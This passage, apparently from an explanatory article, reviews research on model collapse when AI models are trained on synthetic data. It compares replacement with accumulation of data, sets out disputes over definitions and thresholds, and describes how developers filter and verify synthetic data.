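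Moderate inbreeding is not necessarily disastrous either. In parts of Asia and Africa, according to Alvarez and colleagues, 20% to 50% of marriages are between second cousins or closer relatives. They cite an estimate that being the child of first cousins lowers the chance of surviving to age ten by about 4%. For the same degree of inbreeding among the Spanish Habsburgs, they estimate a reduction of about 18%, although the two figures are based on different ways of counting early deaths and both are uncertain. Sadowski's wording likewise doesn't imply that even a small amount of synthetic data is fatal, since his tweet says "so heavily" and he later asked how much is too much.

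The family tree is no guide to that question for models. An outside parent supplies half of a child's genes, which immediately mask many of the other parent's harmful recessive genes. Human writing added to a synthetic dataset may be a much smaller share of the whole, and the model can still learn the errors in the rest.

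## What experiments on training with AI output show

To find the point at which synthetic data does harm, researchers have trained one model on real data, a second on the first one's output, and so on for several rounds, which they call generations. The decline that can follow is known as model collapse, though researchers disagree about how severe a decline must be to count. The best-known experiment is in the paper that *Nature* published shortly before AFP interviewed Sadowski.

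### How errors build up

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues distinguish two stages of collapse. In early collapse, a model loses the rare cases at the edges of the data distribution. In late collapse, its output has little in common with the original data and usually varies much less.

They trace the process, which they first described in a 2023 preprint, to three kinds of error. The main one, statistical error, arises because any sample is finite. Suppose that one sentence in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and a developer draws a thousand sentences from a model that has learned this frequency perfectly. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. A new model trained only on that sample cannot learn about the disease, and neither can any later model in the chain. Expressivity error occurs when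 a model is too simple for its data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may lead to a worse solution than the best one available, even with unlimited data. These errors sometimes cancel out, but more often they add up.

For their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million adjustable numbers. They first fine-tuned it (trained the finished model further) on Wikipedia text. Then they cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed a new dataset, as large as the original, on which they fine-tuned the next model. They continued this for nine generations and repeated the whole experiment five times.

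The results were measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next token, so lower is better. On real Wikipedia text, OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after. When the later generations got no original data, their perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, but they still did much better than the model had before any fine-tuning. In another version, every generation also got a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. But that version used ten passes over the data instead of five, so the real text may not account for the whole difference.

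The sample outputs look worse than the numbers. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with some muddled architectural history, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with different-colored tails. Shumailov and colleagues thought repetition might be the cause, but when they penalized it, perplexity doubled.

The experiment shows that models in a closed chain can degrade within a few generations, but not how fast a commercial model would decline. The model was tiny, and no new human writing entered the chain. The team also generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. This method favors common wording, so it may have caused part of the loss of variety.

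### Grotesque or bland?

Sadowski predicted "exaggerated, grotesque features" in his tweet, while Zitron expected blandness. Experiments on image models produced both, depending on how researchers chose the images for the next round of training.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) compares three training loops. In the fully synthetic loop, each new model trains only on earlier models' output. The synthetic augmentation loop adds the same fixed set of real data every time, and the fresh data loop adds new real data in each generation. "MAD" stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, a play on mad cow disease.

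They also varied how strongly they favored quality over variety. People who use image generators rarely keep every picture, and many generators have a setting that produces more typical, better-looking pictures but fewer unusual ones. Without such selection, a face generator in the fully synthetic loop covered its faces with a cross-hatched pattern that got stronger in every generation. The pattern was probably a faint by-product of the generator's design, which each new model learned as part of a human face. A second generator's handwritten digits were illegible by the tenth generation. With selection, the faces and digits stayed realistic but lost variety even faster. According to *Breaking MAD*, Rice University's account of its own team's research, faces either developed "gridlike scars" or came to look like the same person.

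A bell curve shows why both things happen. If you repeatedly draw a sample from the curve and fit a new curve to it, the middle wanders at random because every sample is slightly off-center, and the width eventually shrinks to nothing. The wandering corresponds to Sadowski's mutant, because the output drifts away from anything in the original data, and the shrinking corresponds to Zitron's bland prose. Selecting the most typical samples makes the curve narrow faster, and a very narrow curve hardly wanders.

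People usually publish the output they like best, so blandness is the more likely result in practice. Later work on text suggests the same. *SynthSentry* (2026), which presents a tool for detecting synthetic text in training data, describes the output of competent models as fluent and broad in vocabulary but short on rare material. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a drift toward the most common patterns. This damage is harder to notice than the output about jackrabbits, because each text looks fine by itself.

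A fixed set of real data slowed the decline in the image experiments but did not stop it. Quality and variety held up when every generation included enough fresh real data, and in simulations with bell curves, a modest amount of synthetic data even improved the result. Above a certain threshold, synthetic data made the result worse, and stronger selection for quality lowered that threshold.

### Replacement and accumulation

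In many early experiments, researchers discarded the old data after each generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, called this "replacement" and compared it with "accumulation", in which developers keep the original data and add each new batch of synthetic data to it.

They worked out the difference exactly for linear regression, which predicts an output as a weighted sum of inputs. Let *d* be the number of inputs, *T* the number of examples in each batch, and σ² the amount of random noise in the outputs. The expected error of the first model, trained on real data, is

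σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1).

With 10 inputs, 111 examples and a noise level of 1, that comes to 0.1. Under replacement, each generation adds the same amount of error again, so the error after *n* generations is *n* times the first. In the example it reaches 1.0 after ten. Under accumulation, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the data. Its noise therefore shifts the model a tenth as far, and because the formula measures squared error, it adds only a hundredth of the original error. After *n* generations the first error has grown by a factor of

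1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*².

After ten generations this factor is about 1.55, which makes the error in the example 0.155. The factor can never exceed π²/6 (about 1.645), no matter how many generations there are.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, which alone might have explained the result. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore considered a third case, in which developers discard the old data but make each new synthetic batch larger. The error grows much more slowly than under ordinary replacement, but it still has no upper limit.

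| Data for generation *n* | Error after 2 generations | After 10 | After 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch only (replacement) | 2 | 10 | 100 | None |
| Synthetic data only, *n* times as much | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.2 | None |
| Original data and all synthetic batches (accumulation) | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.645 |

*Errors are multiples of the first generation's error in linear regression.*

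Language models behaved similarly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. The error rose with each generation under replacement, but stayed level or fell under accumulation. By the eighth generation under replacement, the largest model was writing about "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories in this experiment, so even the first model in each chain learned from other models' output, and it still wrote coherent stories.

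The results for images were less reassuring. Under replacement, a model trained on photographs of faces eventually produced only one face. Accumulation greatly slowed the decline but did not stop it. The model still varied major features such as gender, but it stopped producing details such as glasses. Average error can therefore stay fairly low while rare features disappear.

### How much is too much?

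The amount of synthetic data that a model can tolerate is still in dispute. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that mixing in real data does not solve the problem. They also used linear regression, but studied one round of training in which part of the data came from a source with a systematic mistake. For large datasets, the error is roughly

σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*².

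Here *n* is the total number of examples, *p* is the synthetic share, and *c*² measures how wrong the source is. More data shrinks the first part toward zero but leaves the second unchanged, so beyond some point a larger dataset no longer helps. Dohmatob and colleagues warn that this can happen when only 1% of the examples are synthetic.

The effect in the formula is smaller than the warning suggests. The formula squares the synthetic share, so at 1% the error that remains is a ten-thousandth of what a model would have if it copied the faulty source completely. If σ² and *c*² are both 1, this remainder becomes as large as the ordinary error only once there are 10,000 examples for every input. With a synthetic share of 10%, it takes 100. Such a limit matters to a developer who hopes to improve a model by collecting ever more data, but a model that stops improving is very different from one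 that writes about jackrabbits. In a test with GPT-2, an older language model, synthetic stories slowed the gains from additional data but did not stop them, though Dohmatob and colleagues expected them to stop eventually.

Dohmatob and colleagues' result is compatible with the one on accumulation because the two studies rest on different assumptions about the source of the AI-generated text. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the source's error stays the same size however large the dataset becomes. In the chains that Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied, larger batches produce more accurate models, which then generate better training data. A developer who keeps using text from one flawed model should therefore expect the limit, which is less of a concern if the sources improve.

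Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that much of the dispute comes from researchers defining model collapse differently. They found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any rise in error, error that grows without limit, shrinking variety and the loss of the distribution's tails. In one of the face experiments by Alemohammad and colleagues, the gap between generated and real pictures doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because the pictures had become worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who count it as collapse only if error grows without limit, saw the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

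Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the catastrophic results depend on unrealistic conditions. Nobody deletes the internet after training a model, and the leading companies already hold large collections of text from before ChatGPT. The argument is sound, although two members of the team, including Schaeffer, had worked on the accumulation paper and so were defending their own approach. The team does not expect error to rise catastrophically, but it does expect models to lose some of the tails, the rare cases in the data, and does not know how much or how fast. These cases often concern minority groups, who would bear more of the harm.

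### Training on other models' output

Most of these experiments train a model on its own output or that of its direct predecessors. But Sadowski's tweet was about "other generative AI's", and the difference matters because another model may contain information that the first one lacks.

Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, tested this with three copies of OPT-350m, a larger relative of the model in the *Nature* experiment. They fine-tuned each copy on a different set of questions; two sets covered science and one covered grade-school math. For 15 generations, they then pooled the three models' output and used it for further training. When half the training data was synthetic and half original, models improved at tasks the others had been fine-tuned for. On one such task, a model's error score fell from about 3 to about 2, matching the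 score of the model fine-tuned for it. When all the training data was synthetic, errors tended to rise.

The models also became more alike. Training on each other's output therefore helps for a while, as marrying outside the family did for the Habsburgs, but the benefit runs out once every model has learned what the others' training data could add. Real models may gain less than these three did, because their training data already overlaps. Vu and colleagues note that early versions of GPT, Llama and PaLM, from three companies, were all trained on data from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The experiment was small and added no new human data after the start, so it cannot show how soon today's models would stop gaining from each other's output.

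### What developers do now

An engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, told AFP in 2024 that the disaster scenario in the *Nature* paper was unrealistic because developers do not train models on round after round of synthetic data. This is a fair objection to the closed chain, but developers can still collect synthetic data unintentionally when they gather web pages or pay crowd workers who secretly use a language model.

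Developers also train models on synthetic data on purpose, which suggests that not every use of it ruins a model. Microsoft trained its early Phi models partly on synthetic textbooks. In August 2025 the company DatologyAI published lessons from using synthetic data in training runs of trillions of tokens. *It's All Training* (2026) proposes a fully synthetic recipe for language models, and *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes NVIDIA's tool for producing synthetic data.

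Several precautions separate this practice from the early experiments. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) lists prompts that ask for more varied output, detectors that help developers choose more human-like text, and checks that remove errors. Checks can help most because they add information from outside the model. A developer can have a model write many solutions to a programming problem, run them, and keep only those that pass tests. The next model then learns from solutions that work, even if most of the first model's attempts failed. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) noted that, without such outside knowledge, research had found ways to limit but not fully prevent the decline in a closed loop.

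However, checking for correct answers does not protect variety. No test can establish that an essay's style is unusual enough, and keeping only the best-looking essays repeats the selection that made the generated faces look alike. Developers who want only correct answers still have reason to care about variety. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small model learned from synthetic math problems, and its performance was correlated with the variety of those problems.

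Filtering web pages is harder because their origin is often unknown. Watermarks, hidden signals that mark a model's output, could help identify synthetic pages, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) includes them among the remedies. But Alemohammad and colleagues warn that later models might learn the watermark and amplify it, as the face generator did with its cross-hatching. Developers may also filter less as computing power grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that raw Common Crawl data would train better models than filtered data, but only with an enormous amount of computing. Most of the data behind that projection dates from before 2023 and probably contains little AI text, so the projection is weak evidence on whether developers could safely stop removing such text.

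The best models have kept improving as AI text has spread online. This is strong evidence against general collapse, because models losing their basic abilities would not keep scoring higher on a broad range of standard tests. It does not prove that synthetic data is harmless, since better training methods could outweigh some damage, and nobody outside the companies that make these models can compare them with versions trained only on human data.

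Rising scores also don't rule out a loss of variety. Benchmarks mostly measure whether a model gets a task right, and a model can do that while giving everyone similar answers. Average scores can also hide worse performance on rare cases. If rare cases make up 1% of a test and a model's error on them doubles, the average error rises by only about 1%, assuming rare and common cases were equally hard to begin with. A small improvement on the common cases would offset that increase.
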